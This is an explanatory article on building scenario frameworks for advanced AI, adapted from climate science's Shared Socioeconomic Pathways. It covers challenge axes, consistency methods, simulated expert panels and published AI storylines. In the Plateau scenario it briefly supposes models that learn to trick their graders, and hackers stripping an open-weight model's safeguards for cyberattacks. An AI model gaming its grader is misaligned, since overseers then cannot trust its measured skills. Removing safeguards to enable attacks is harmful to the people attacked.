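# Scenario frameworks for advanced AI that combine storylines with challenges to mitigation and adaptation

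## What these frameworks are and where the design came from

A scenario framework is a set of contrasting descriptions of the future, built to a common structure so that researchers and officials can test the same policy in each. In the 2010s climate researchers developed an unusual version in which they describe each future in words, then rate separately how hard people in that world would find it to reduce the risk at its source and how hard they would find it to cope with what comes. The best-known result is the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how world society might develop during this century. Researchers who study advanced AI, meaning systems able to do much of the intellectual work that people do, have started to borrow from this design. They face a similar problem, since the size of the hazard depends partly on what society does, which nobody can predict.

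### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, often with a probability attached. A scenario is a description of one coherent way things could go, which people use to test plans without claiming that it is the likely one. Events can prove a forecast wrong, but a scenario can be useful even if nothing like it happens, provided that someone learned something by trying out a plan in it.

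Scenarios matter most under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on which causes are important or how likely the outcomes are. Suppose a government has to decide now how to license AI developers, and its advisers think that three companies will probably lead the field in ten years. Rules written for three companies may work well with three but fail completely if there are thirty, or if anyone can download a comparable system for free. A planner who works only from the best guess may miss this, whereas testing the rules in several futures would reveal it. The planner could then look for rules that work tolerably in all of those futures, or at least know which assumption the plan depends on. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) argues that AI governance strategists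 should complement forecasts with scenarios, because neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods produces reliable predictions in this field.

### Storyline, mitigation and adaptation

A storyline is a written account of how and why a scenario's world develops. In one possible storyline for a small town worried about house fires, young families move away, absent landlords put off repairs to old wiring, and the volunteer fire brigade can no longer fill its shifts. Mitigation means reducing a risk at its source, which in the town means replacing the wiring. Adaptation means changing things so that a given hazard does less harm, for instance by fitting smoke alarms. The storyline gives some indication of how hard each response would be. Absent landlords make rewiring difficult, the lack of volunteers makes firefighting difficult, and solving one problem would do little to solve the other.

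*Enhancing engagement between the population, environment, and climate research communities* gives switching to renewable energy as an example of climate mitigation, if the switch lowers greenhouse gas emissions. Climate adaptation means adjusting to the actual or expected climate to limit harm or exploit opportunities. For AI, mitigation means changing which capabilities developers create and how those capabilities spread, as when a company withholds a model skilled at hacking. Adaptation means changing society so that the same capabilities, spread in the same way, do less harm, as when a hospital fixes weak points in its own software.

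Brian O'Neill, a climate scenario researcher who led much of the work on the SSPs, and his co-authors give two reasons for writing storylines when models run on numbers (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015, *The roads ahead*). First, some important factors, such as political stability or the quality of institutions, are hard to project as quantities. Second, a storyline explains how the quantities are connected, for example why population grows quickly in the same world in which schooling stagnates.

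### From the 2000 emissions scenarios to the SSPs

Climate scenarios were first made for climate modellers, who needed estimates of future emissions as inputs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, organised the work. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the panel, traces the history. An expert group produced four scenarios for the IPCC's first assessment in 1990, and six more followed in 1992. In 2000 a team of fifty authors published a far more ambitious set in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. They wrote four storylines and placed them along two axes, one from regional to global and the other from economic to environmental. Modelling groups turned the storylines into 40 scenarios, and the team picked six of these as markers, or representative scenarios for others to use.

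Each scenario from 2000 combined a description of a society with the emissions that a model calculated for it. One drawback was that researchers had to work in sequence, with climate modellers waiting for the emissions figures and the people who study floods or harvests waiting for the climate modellers. Another was that the scenarios were chosen mainly to cover a wide range of emissions, which did not guarantee a wide range of societies with different abilities to cope.

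The overhaul began in 2005. A year later the IPCC handed scenario production to the research community and kept a facilitating role. According to *Scenarios*, the researchers wanted scenarios that would serve more purposes, especially studying policies and impacts. They also wanted to separate climate projections from assumptions about society so that work on both could advance in parallel.

The researchers ended up with two products instead of one. The Representative Concentration Pathways describe how greenhouse gas concentrations might change. Researchers selected four from published model runs, without trying to give them a common set of social assumptions. They labelled the four 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5, after the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere would trap by the end of the century. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe societies and contain no concentrations.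 *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (O'Neill, Carter and colleagues, 2020) calls both products "incomplete by design". A researcher completes them by combining a society with a level of climate change in a table known as the scenario matrix.

Besides concentrations, the SSPs leave out further climate change and new climate policy. Each SSP is therefore a reference scenario to which others can add warming or policies and measure the difference. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2013), in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, use biodiversity as an example. A changing climate affects biodiversity in reality, but an SSP excludes that effect so that someone can later add the warming and estimate the damage. They acknowledge that an SSP taken alone may therefore not be a plausible future.

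### The challenge space

Scenario designers have to choose a few future societies from endless possibilities. The team behind the 2000 scenarios started with causes, such as globalisation, and asked where they would lead. In the 2013 paper, O'Neill and colleagues propose starting with outcomes. They take the two that users of climate scenarios mostly want to know about, how hard mitigation would be and how hard adaptation would be, and make them the axes of a chart called the challenge space. They then look for combinations of social trends that would put a world in each part of the chart.

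In this scheme, challenges to mitigation come from two sources. One is anything that raises emissions in the absence of climate policy, such as rapid economic growth powered by fossil fuels, because it leaves more emissions to cut. The other is anything that weakens a society's capacity to cut them, such as a shortage of technical options, money or political will. The scheme excludes the ambition of the climate target because a stricter target makes mitigation harder in any society.

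Challenges to adaptation depend on how many people and assets are exposed to a hazard, how badly it harms them, and how well society can adjust. The paper's example is a heat wave. A population concentrated in cities is more exposed, an elderly one suffers more, and a good public health system reduces the harm. The definition again excludes the hazard itself. The paper also defines both axes relative to a middle-of-the-road outlook, so "low" means the problem is easier than expected for that period, not necessarily easier than today's.

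In *The roads ahead*, O'Neill and colleagues filled the space with five storylines. They named the storylines after roads to stress that each describes development over time rather than a single year.

| Pathway | Challenges to mitigation | Challenges to adaptation | The world in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Low | Low | Cooperation improves, inequality falls, consumption becomes less wasteful |
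| SSP2, Middle of the road | Moderate | Moderate | Trends stay close to historical patterns |
| SSP3, Regional rivalry | High | High | Nationalism revives, trade shrinks, development slows |
| SSP4, Inequality | Low | High | A connected elite pulls away from a poor majority |
| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled development | High | Low | Fast growth and good schooling, powered by coal, oil and gas |

SSP1 and SSP3 are the intuitive cases. In SSP1, effective institutions and low energy demand make it easier to cut emissions, while rising well-being leaves people better able to cope with climate change. In SSP3, much the same failures hinder both mitigation and adaptation. Countries focus on their own regions and put security first, and they struggle to cooperate on emissions. Their technology advances slowly, and weak investment in education leaves many people vulnerable.

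That link does not hold in SSP4. Modest economic growth limits emissions, and the high-tech part of the economy has both low-carbon technology and the expertise to use it. A small international political and business class holds power and can act quickly if it decides to. But much of humanity has little education and no access to working institutions, so droughts and floods hit them hard. SSP5 roughly reverses this pattern. Governments invest heavily in health and schooling, incomes rise almost everywhere, and engineers build strong infrastructure, which helps people withstand a changing climate. But this prosperity depends on abundant fossil fuels and energy-intensive ways of life, and the public shows little concern for the global environment.

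Including a central pathway, SSP2, went against most guides to scenario design, which recommend an even number of scenarios because users tend to treat the central case in an odd-numbered set as the forecast. The SSP developers knew this advice, but users of earlier sets had picked a favourite anyway, and an explicit centre would also keep the other four pathways from drifting towards the middle. They insist that SSP2 is no likelier than the rest, and note that actual emissions have often run near the top of the range in earlier scenarios. Users still favour the central case to some extent. By 2020, SSP2 was the most used pathway, at about 30% of use. Yet Keywan Riahi, who coordinated the development of the SSPs, said in a June 2025 TerraDaily news report that the world had in recent years largely developed in line with SSP3, though the fit was far from perfect.

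### Why two axes and not one

SSP2, SSP4 and SSP5 call for very different priorities, but a single scale from good to bad would place them close together, between SSP1 at the good end and SSP3 at the bad end. In SSP4, a government would probably do most good by extending schools, clinics and disaster relief to people who lack them. In SSP5, those services largely exist, and the unsolved problem is the energy supply. Averaging the challenges to mitigation and adaptation would hide this difference, which policymakers need to know. A scale of human development would be even more misleading, since SSP5 would rank near the top despite its energy problem.

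The two-axis chart also made room for SSP4, which the older scheme had missed. When O'Neill and colleagues compared their five starting points with the IPCC's scenarios from 2000, they found rough counterparts for SSP1, SSP3 and SSP5 but none for SSP4, though scenario sets outside the IPCC had come closer. SSP4 is a world that could cut its emissions fairly easily and still leave most of its poor unprotected, a combination that is easy to overlook when the axes are globalisation and environmental concern.

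The 2013 paper raises a serious objection to its own framework. Education, money and competent government help with both mitigation and adaptation, so the two difficulties may tend to rise and fall together. If so, real futures would cluster along the diagonal from SSP1 to SSP3, and one scale would capture most of the variation. The paper leaves the question open but gives reasons to doubt this link. The organisations that handle disaster relief or advise farmers are often not the ones that matter for cutting emissions, and each axis includes things besides capacity, such as how much a society emits to begin with.

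Later modelling partly fits the idea of separate axes. O'Neill and colleagues report in their 2020 review that several models could reach the highest of the four concentration pathways only in SSP5, the rich and well-protected world. Wealth and large emissions can therefore occur together in a consistent set of numbers. This does not show that such a world is likely, because the modellers started from a storyline written to make mitigation hard. The case for two axes rests more on their usefulness. A world where one challenge is high and the other low can be worth studying even at modest odds if plans that assume the two rise and fall together would fail there.

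The 2020 review counted more than 1,380 analyses that used the SSPs. Over 580 of them drew on the storylines and not just the figures for population or income, and more than 700 combined the SSPs with concentration pathways. Because so many groups start from the same five SSPs, assessors can compare a study of water shortages with one of crop yields without reconciling two sets of assumptions.

### What exists for AI

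Work on AI has produced several sets of storylines, and at least one draws directly on the climate work. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, names the SSPs among the projects that inspired its five AI scenarios, but it arranges them by the pace of progress and how concentrated AI development becomes. Those are driving forces, as in the climate scenarios of 2000, rather than challenges to mitigation and adaptation.

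The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly high-income countries, also built four AI scenarios on two axes, one for safety and responsibility and one for inclusion and access. These axes only superficially resemble those of the challenge space. They reflect how far global governance prioritises each aim, so each scenario already includes a policy response, whereas a challenge axis measures how hard a response would be before anyone has made one.

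Approaching the connection from the climate side, Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* that the SSPs need to take better account of emerging technologies, especially AI. That would improve climate scenarios, but it would not by itself produce a framework for the risks of AI. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full AI counterpart to the SSPs, with storylines, a rating of each storyline on both challenge axes, and model runs that quantify them.

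## From driving forces to a set of consistent worlds

The developers of the SSPs began with the outcomes they wanted to cover. Most scenario teams begin with driving forces, the factors that shape the future, such as the number of leading AI developers or relations between the United States and China. Each driving force can take several states, and a scenario combines one state of each. The number of combinations grows quickly with each added driving force. Convergence Analysis estimates that an analyst can reason directly through about four to six driving forces, depending on how many states each has.

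Its example is a study by Hua and Belfield of whether the European Union could still enforce competition law as AI develops. Four driving forces with three possible states each and a fifth with six gave them 486 combinations. They assessed the law against each driving force separately, which is manageable but misses effects that arise only when the forces combine. For instance, late arrival of very capable AI may look safer than early arrival, but early arrival could be preferable if AI systems turn out to be easy to align, meaning that they reliably share their developers' goals.

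In morphological analysis, the analyst lists the possible states of each driving force, forms every combination, discards most of them as inconsistent and groups the rest. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its 2025 AI scenarios this way and published enough detail for others to recompute part of the work.

### Choosing the driving forces

CFG started with 25 candidate driving forces, which it calls parameters (its tables name 22 of them). A candidate passed the first test, decision relevance, if a change in it could alter major choices, for example by redirecting billions in AI investment or reshaping an international agreement.

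The second test was causal independence. CFG set aside ten candidates as upstream because they matter mainly through their effect on something else. A global recession, for example, would slow AI by cutting developers' funding. CFG set aside three more as downstream, including job losses, which it thought would largely follow from how autonomous AI systems become. It gave each of the remaining nine a yes-or-no definition.

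| Driving force | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI R&D | AI agents could speed up AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
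| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI systems share their developer's goals even where people can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
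| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched large projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict development above a threshold |

Yes-or-no definitions limit the number of combinations but lose information. If a Chinese developer were ahead, it is unclear whether "narrow US lead" should be yes, because the American developer is certainly less than a year ahead, or no, because it has no lead at all. A third state would have solved this but added 256 combinations.

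The independence test also left a gap on adaptation, one of the framework's two challenge axes. Nearly all of the nine driving forces concern AI systems, the companies that build them and governments competing over them. None describes how well hospitals, schools or welfare offices would cope. CFG considered job losses and economic crises, which bear on that question more directly, but set them aside. The list also mixes a policy response (a safety agreement) with something closer to a level of hazard (automated R&D), which the climate design keeps separate. SSP-style reference scenarios would have to leave out both and include more about society.

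Software can select the driving forces, but the results may be odd. Costa and Aparicio (2025), in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, searched a database of academic papers, sorted the results into six topics by their vocabulary, and rated each topic for impact and uncertainty. Digital education, renewable energy and financial technology rated highest, and another of the six topics was molecular medicine and cancer. The procedure identified what academics write about in papers that mention AI, which is a poor guide to what would distinguish one AI future from another.

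### Counting what the rules remove

Nine yes-or-no driving forces give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG looked for pairs and triplets of states that should not occur together instead of reading through every combination, because ruling out one pair removes all 128 combinations that contain it. This saves much more work in larger sets. Convergence Analysis describes a set by Kilian and colleagues with 14 driving forces and 47 states in total, which form 15,116,544 combinations but at most 1,081 pairs.

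Some teams grade the pairs for consistency before deciding which to eliminate. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which builds scenarios of human technology to work out what traces might be visible from afar, scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and eliminated eight of the twenty. A language model supplied arguments about the pairs, and the researchers made the decisions.

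The table shows CFG's four exclusion rules applied one after another. "Newly removed" is smaller than "removed alone" where an earlier rule has already removed some of the same combinations.

| Combination excluded | Removed alone | Newly removed | Left of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated R&D and no scalable alignment | 128 | 128 | 384 |
| US–China rivalry without automated R&D | 128 | 64 | 320 |
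| Clear front-runner and narrow US lead, with no safety agreement | 64 | 40 | 280 |
| Powerful open-weight models with one of the two guardrail states | 128 | 70 | 210 |

A shorter calculation confirms the total. Automated R&D, alignment and rivalry can combine in eight ways, and the first two rules leave five of them. Front-runner, US lead and agreement can also combine in eight ways, and the third rule leaves seven. Open-weight models and guardrails can combine in four ways, three of which are consistent. No rule applies to useful agents, so both of its states remain. Multiplying 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 gives 210.

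### Where judgement enters

Only the front-runner rule excludes a combination that is close to contradictory. If an American company is a year ahead of everyone, the American lead over China cannot be under a year. CFG makes an exception for worlds with a safety agreement, in which countries might coordinate AI development. Its explanation of the rule mistakenly describes the narrow lead as "at least 1 year". The two states would be compatible under that description, so the definition in the table of driving forces must be the intended one.

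The rivalry rule is a judgement of plausibility. CFG argues that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the very fast gains that automated research could bring. This seems doubtful, because the United States started the Manhattan Project before anyone knew that an atomic bomb would work, and two governments could similarly race to develop automated research that neither yet has.

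The alignment rule is stranger, because it deletes the worlds that have neither automated research nor an alignment method. CFG argues that AI systems will probably be less capable and less autonomous if they cannot automate research, so misalignment is less dangerous and the state of alignment matters less. That is a good reason to merge the worlds with and without an alignment method, which would leave the same number of worlds as deleting the ones without it. But taken literally, the deletion means that alignment is solved in every remaining world without automated research, which excludes the situation at the time CFG was writing.

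CFG's prose and notation contradict each other on open-weight models. The prose drops worlds that have powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, so misuse occurs in every remaining world with such models. The notation drops worlds in which such models exist and guardrails fail, so large-scale misuse never occurs in the remaining worlds with such models. Both rules remove one of four combinations and leave 210 worlds, but the two sets differ. CFG almost certainly meant the prose rule, because it explains that it left out the harmless version "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policymakers and the set had to stay manageable.

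Researchers can legitimately drop a combination as irrelevant, but relevance depends on the question they are studying. A world where dangerous capabilities spread freely but do little damage would be among the most useful for studying adaptation, because researchers could ask what protected it.

### From 210 combinations to ten narratives

The four rules removed 59% of the combinations, leaving 210. CFG then cut these by 95%, to about ten narratives, through discussion. Its team started from situations it considered essential, such as competition between the United States and China turning into conflict. For this situation, it assumed automated R&D, a narrow American lead and no safety agreement. If rivalry is also set to "yes", 12 of the 210 combinations fit. CFG asked whether the remaining differences, such as whether alignment is solved, would change what a decision-maker should do, and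 merged the combinations whose differences would not.

Twenty outside experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on the drafts. CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep the group independent of commercial interests. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some of the experts suggested a long, tense standoff instead, so it wrote both endings. It also revised an ending in its scenario of very rapid progress after Chinese developers released competitive open-weight models.

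A second team applying the same four rules could get the same 210 combinations, but would probably not arrive at the same ten narratives. CFG acknowledges this and presents its account as a record of what it did, without claiming that others could replicate the method. Complete automation would be hard because of what people usually want from scenarios. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists the common criteria: a scenario should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant and challenging, and the set should contain real differences. Relevance depends on who will use the scenarios, and how challenging a scenario is depends on what those users already expect.

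### Cross-impact balance

Checking pairs also ignores how strongly driving forces influence one another. It treats each pair as either acceptable or unacceptable, but several weak influences can outweigh a strong one. Cross-impact balance, a method from 2001, accounts for this. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes how it works.

Experts judge whether each state of a driving force directly promotes or hinders each state of the other driving forces. They usually score the influence from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores for one state's influence on all the states of another driving force add up to zero, since promoting one of those states hinders the rest.

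The following example and its scores are invented for illustration. It has three driving forces: the cost of training a leading AI model, the number of leading developers, and whether the best models are closed or open. Each row shows how one state influences the states in the columns.

| | Costs high | Costs low | Few developers | Many developers | Models closed | Models open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
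| **Costs high** | – | – | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Costs low** | – | – | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Few developers** | 0 | 0 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| **Many developers** | +1 | −1 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| **Models closed** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| **Models open** | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | – | – |

The reasoning behind the scores might be that high costs keep newcomers out, competition among many developers raises the price of chips, latecomers release their models openly to win users, and open models spare rivals the cost of starting from scratch.

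To test a world, the analyst takes the rows for its three states and adds up each column. Take high costs, many developers and closed models. "Few developers" receives +2 from high costs and +1 from closed models, a total of +3, while "many developers" receives −3. But this world is supposed to have many developers, so it fails. A world passes if, for every driving force, the assumed state scores at least as high as each alternative. In symbols, where $C_{ij}(z_i, l)$ is the influence of the assumed state $z_i$ of driving force $i$ on state $l$ of driving force $j$, the test is

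$$\sum_i C_{ij}(z_i, z_j) \ge \sum_i C_{ij}(z_i, l) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ and } l.$$

Two of the eight possible worlds are consistent. One has high costs, few developers and closed models, and all its influences point the same way or are zero. The other has low costs, many developers and open models. The many developers push costs up by 1, but the open models push them down by 2, so the net effect still favors low costs. An analyst who checked pairs and banned "many developers with low costs" would have excluded this world.

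The second world depends on one judgement about the chip market. If experts rated the upward effect of chip competition on costs at 3 instead of 1, high costs would score +1 and low costs −1. The second world would then fail the test, leaving only the closed world. A rating of 2 would produce a tie, which the test allows.

An analyst can also try to repair a world that fails the test by switching each driving force to its highest-scoring state and repeating the test, a procedure Weimer-Jehle calls succession. It often ends in a consistent world but can cycle. In the invented example, low costs, few developers and closed models lead to high costs, many developers and closed models, then to high costs, few developers and open models, then back to the start. If the analyst corrects only the costs first, the process immediately settles in the closed world. The updating rule can change where a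 given starting point leads, but not which worlds are consistent.

The test is so strict that only 2 of 243 combinations pass in Weimer-Jehle's own example, in which five people influence one another's opinions and each opinion can be positive, neutral or negative. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) cites criticism by Salo and colleagues that such tests can leave very few scenarios or none. One remedy is to accept small inconsistencies. Weimer-Jehle measures a world's inconsistency as the largest gap between the score of an assumed state and the score of its best alternative. The failing world above has a gap of 6, from −3 to +3.

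### What the method found in the SSPs

Climate researchers took this more tolerant approach when they applied cross-impact balance to the SSP design, while others were still developing the storylines. They asked 74 experts which factors matter most for the challenges to mitigation and adaptation. They took 13 driving forces from the 25 replies that came in time, including income per person, quality of governance and carbon intensity. Each force could follow a low, medium or high trend, which gave 1,594,323 combinations.

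The matrix needed 1,404 scores, too many and too varied for one person, so 19 experts each filled in a part close to their own field. The researchers kept the 1,000 least inconsistent combinations, which had inconsistency scores from 0 to 9, compared with 93 or more for the worst. They then rated how far each driving force would hinder mitigation or adaptation and placed every combination in the challenge space.

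All five parts of the space contained some of the 1,000 combinations, but the spread was very uneven. In 850 of them, the two challenges were low, medium or high together. This is evidence for an objection that O'Neill and colleagues had raised against their own framework, that the challenges may rise and fall together. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 850 include the central area, where both challenges are moderate, and because giving some driving forces more weight produced more worlds in which the two challenges differed.

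Quality of governance mattered most clearly for adaptation. The researchers had divided the expert judgements into two panels, and in both, challenges to adaptation were high where governance was poor. The first panel's scores also yielded a causal account of SSP4, in which innovation makes emissions easier to cut while poor governance keeps incomes and schooling from improving much. The second panel's scores did not reproduce the role of innovation. The method offered less support for SSP5. Its worlds had high population growth and good governance, but the researchers found no particular logic behind either and attributed both to how they had sorted the combinations.

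### From a consistent world to a sequence of events

Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that morphological analysis and cross-impact balance both produce an end state but not the path to it, so a combination that passes the test is not yet a storyline. CFG wrote these paths by hand, drafting each scenario year by year. Some of its scenarios share their opening years and separate at a particular event, which makes it easier for readers to see what caused the difference.

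Abdelwahed and colleagues instead use software to search for sequences of events. The analyst describes a starting situation, the events that can occur and the conditions that must hold throughout. In their oil-crisis example, an embargo can continue only while the cartel stays united, so the program rejects any sequence in which the cartel splits while its embargo remains in force. They tested the approach on six countries. Each of the 15 pairs of countries can be at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations. Starting from relations on 1 January 2021 and allowing at most five events, the program found eight distinct outcomes. Each of the three wars that broke out among these countries over the next five years appears in one of those outcomes. That is a good result, but the test was run in 2026, so hindsight may have influenced the choice of countries and events.

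Analysts can also use cross-impact balance to produce sequences by running it over several periods and letting the scores or the situation change between them. Ross, who develops such methods, warns against reading too much into the results, which are expert judgements carried forward in time. Nobody has validated the mechanism against data as economists would validate a model.

### Language models as the expert panel

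Both methods need a lot of expert time, but participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few people understand both AI development and the areas where it might do harm. Many were therefore keen to find out whether language models could stand in for experts, although some worried that the idea was new and lacked empirical support.

Ross and Ross (2026) simulated an expert panel on Germany's energy transition in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*. A single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts in fields such as technology, infrastructure and public behaviour. They instructed it to argue, record dissent and then reach a consensus on each item. The simulated panel chose 15 driving forces with three states each. It then scored each influence and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

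Next, a program simulated the years from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps, 10,000 times. Each run varied the scores at random, with wider variation where confidence was low, and added random shocks. The same language model then played ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and households, who compared four of the resulting pathways and picked one. Finally, it played three modelling specialists who turned the chosen pathway into numbers. Ross and Ross say the whole process takes days instead of months. They kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words, so anyone can look up the argument behind a score, which is rarely possible with a human workshop.

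The chosen pathway shows a problem with using such output as a storyline. German climate policy stays moderate until 2040 and tightens sharply in 2045. The tightening comes from a random draw, because the panel had assigned probabilities to policy changes between periods. A storyline should explain why things happen, and here a writer would have to invent the reason afterwards. Ross and Ross caution that passing the consistency test does not guarantee a coherent narrative. They also note that the results depend on the set-up, which included an instruction to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions. No human intervened at any stage, and Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel.

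Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, did make such comparisons, but of numerical estimates rather than influence scores. They repeated three expert studies, two on cyberattacks and one on melting ice sheets, with language models simulating panels of five experts. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. In one of the cyber studies, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The largest gaps between models and people were in long-range projections and open-ended counts. The gap in long-range projections matters for scenario builders because their work is mostly about the long range.

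Lorenz and Fritz also measured the diversity of simulated panels. In the other cyber study, different experts played by the same model were 2.4 points apart on average before discussion and only 0.5 points apart afterwards. When different models played the same expert, the gap was 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 afterwards. Five experts played by one model, as in the German study, are therefore closer to a single opinion than to a real panel. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found something similar in security surveys. Human experts gave varied and sometimes conflicting answers, while the models tended towards moderate, generic ones even when told to play distinct characters. The models' answers also changed little between survey years, while human opinion shifted.

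This is a bigger drawback for scenarios than for estimates. Someone estimating a probability may want an average of expert opinion, but a scenario team also needs the unusual judgement that makes an unexpected world consistent, like the score for chip prices in the invented example. Ross and Ross mention that the panel could use several different models instead of one. Judging by the figures from Lorenz and Fritz, that would add more real disagreement than giving the same model more characters to play. Human experts could then concentrate on the scores that differ between models and those that decide whether a world stays in the consistent set.

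## Published storylines for advanced AI

A writer turning a consistent combination of driving forces into a usable storyline has to choose a starting point, put the events in causal order and track each driving force as the story goes on. The storyline also needs enough detail for a modeller to set inputs such as economic growth or the share of firms that use AI. The Plateau, one of five scenarios that CFG published in July 2025, meets some of these requirements much better than the others.

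### The Plateau from start to finish

The Plateau starts in mid-2025 from four assumptions. AI capabilities level off as developers run out of high-quality data, AI agents struggle with long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose interest in ever-larger projects. Developers try to work around the data shortage by training models through trial and error on tasks that software can grade. But each kind of task needs its own grading software, and the models often learn to trick the grader, so skill at one task carries over poorly to others. A trade war with China also makes American data centres more expensive, and analysts expect a recession.

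By late 2026, developers lack both the data and the money for much larger models, so they turn to smaller ones that run on phones and laptops. In early 2027 the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, makes a last attempt at a larger model, with five times the computing power of any public one. The scenario has two endings, depending on whether this works.

In "A bright winter", the attempt brings only modest gains. AI stocks crash and some start-ups close, but tens of millions of people keep using coding assistants, research tools and digital companions. Slower change gives most people time to adapt. Doctors, for instance, learn to cross-check an AI system's recommendations. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services have strengthened their defences.

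In "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds. Rivals poach FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods, and four months later another company, OmniAI, releases a comparable open-weight model. OmniAI protects the model against malicious modification, but a research collective breaks the protection in December 2027 without making the model less capable. Hackers then use uncensored versions to attack on a scale that small companies and municipal governments cannot handle. The United States, the EU and China respond by banning the open release of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, but copies are already in circulation.

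The causal order is clear enough for a critic to dispute individual steps. For example, much of the damage in the second ending occurs because few people listen when OmniAI urges the world to upgrade its cybersecurity. If companies acted on the warning, the same model would probably do much less harm.

The driving forces are harder to classify. In the second ending, FrontierAI gets past the ceiling on capabilities, which reverses the scenario's first assumption. Classifying the Plateau as a world of weak AI would therefore be wrong for that ending from mid-2027 onwards. The scenario also lacks the numbers most models need. CFG gives the computing power of the largest training runs and a 20% jump in a chipmaker's shares, but an economist would have to make up the rate of economic growth, the share of firms using AI and the number of cyberattacks.

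CFG's scenarios differ in how concentrated AI development becomes, as well as in the pace of progress. In Big AI, capable agents raise productivity but still need human oversight. Deepfake crises in 2027 push the United States towards restricting open models, investors demand closed ones, and a few companies take over the market. In one ending, tireless digital workers drive growth while labour and ethics fall behind. In the other, a handful of companies control AI so completely that governments cannot challenge them.

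These stories already include governments' policy responses to events as they happen. To study the effect of a ban on open models, for example, a researcher would first have to write a version of "Decentralised mayhem" without the ban.

### Similar technology in different societies

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leaves out intervention by the UK government so that departments can add their own policies and see how they perform. This makes it the closest of the AI scenario sets to the reference scenarios of climate research. It combines six critical uncertainties: AI's capability, distribution, security and adoption, the displacement of workers, and global cooperation. It rates each from 1 to 5, which describes the driving forces more clearly than prose alone, although a modeller would still have to convert the adoption score into a quantity.

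The set has three technological trajectories to 2030, two of which contain a pair of scenarios. In one pair, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn, adoption is limited, job losses are concentrated in certain sectors, and security measures contain most harms. In Open Frontier, adoption is much wider, many more workers lose their jobs, and security measures are less effective. Similar technology can therefore do very different amounts of damage, but we can't tell why from this pair because access to AI, adoption, security and international cooperation all differ between the two scenarios.

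The second pair assumes that AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most of the work, employers create many new roles, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI does most tasks without people, and the profits largely go overseas. Whether the profits go overseas depends on the reader's country. An American official would expect much of the money to come to the United States, and might think the country better placed to look after displaced workers.

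In Take-Off, the fifth scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety as they race. No scenario in the set combines equally capable AI with a society that copes well, so a planner cannot use the set to judge how much good preparation would help at that level of capability. This gap is unsurprising, because the selection method did not guarantee matching pairs. Experts voted on a shortlist of 13, and the Government Office for Science chose as its original five scenarios those the experts judged most diverse and informative.

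The scenarios leave out British policy but still include other policies. In Augmented Growth, international standards keep AI systems mostly secure, so an official who wants to test British support for such standards will find them already in place.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) vary the technology itself. They wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, whose 2024 scenarios had varied the priorities of global governance instead. Their four scenarios differ mainly in how much AI systems can do by 2030 and how much supervision they need:

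- **Progress Stalls:** AI quickly does a range of tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs detailed prompting and review.
- **Progress Slows:** AI does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and people review its important decisions.
- **Progress Continues:** AI does many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, working within broad limits that people set.
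- **Progress Accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can revise its own strategy, though most robots still lag behind human workers.

Each scenario also has two variants, because Hobbs and colleagues score nine abilities separately, including language, social interaction, memory and physical manipulation. In Progress Continues, the AI can be "forgetful" or confined to digital work. Progress Accelerates has one variant for artificial general intelligence and another for superintelligence.

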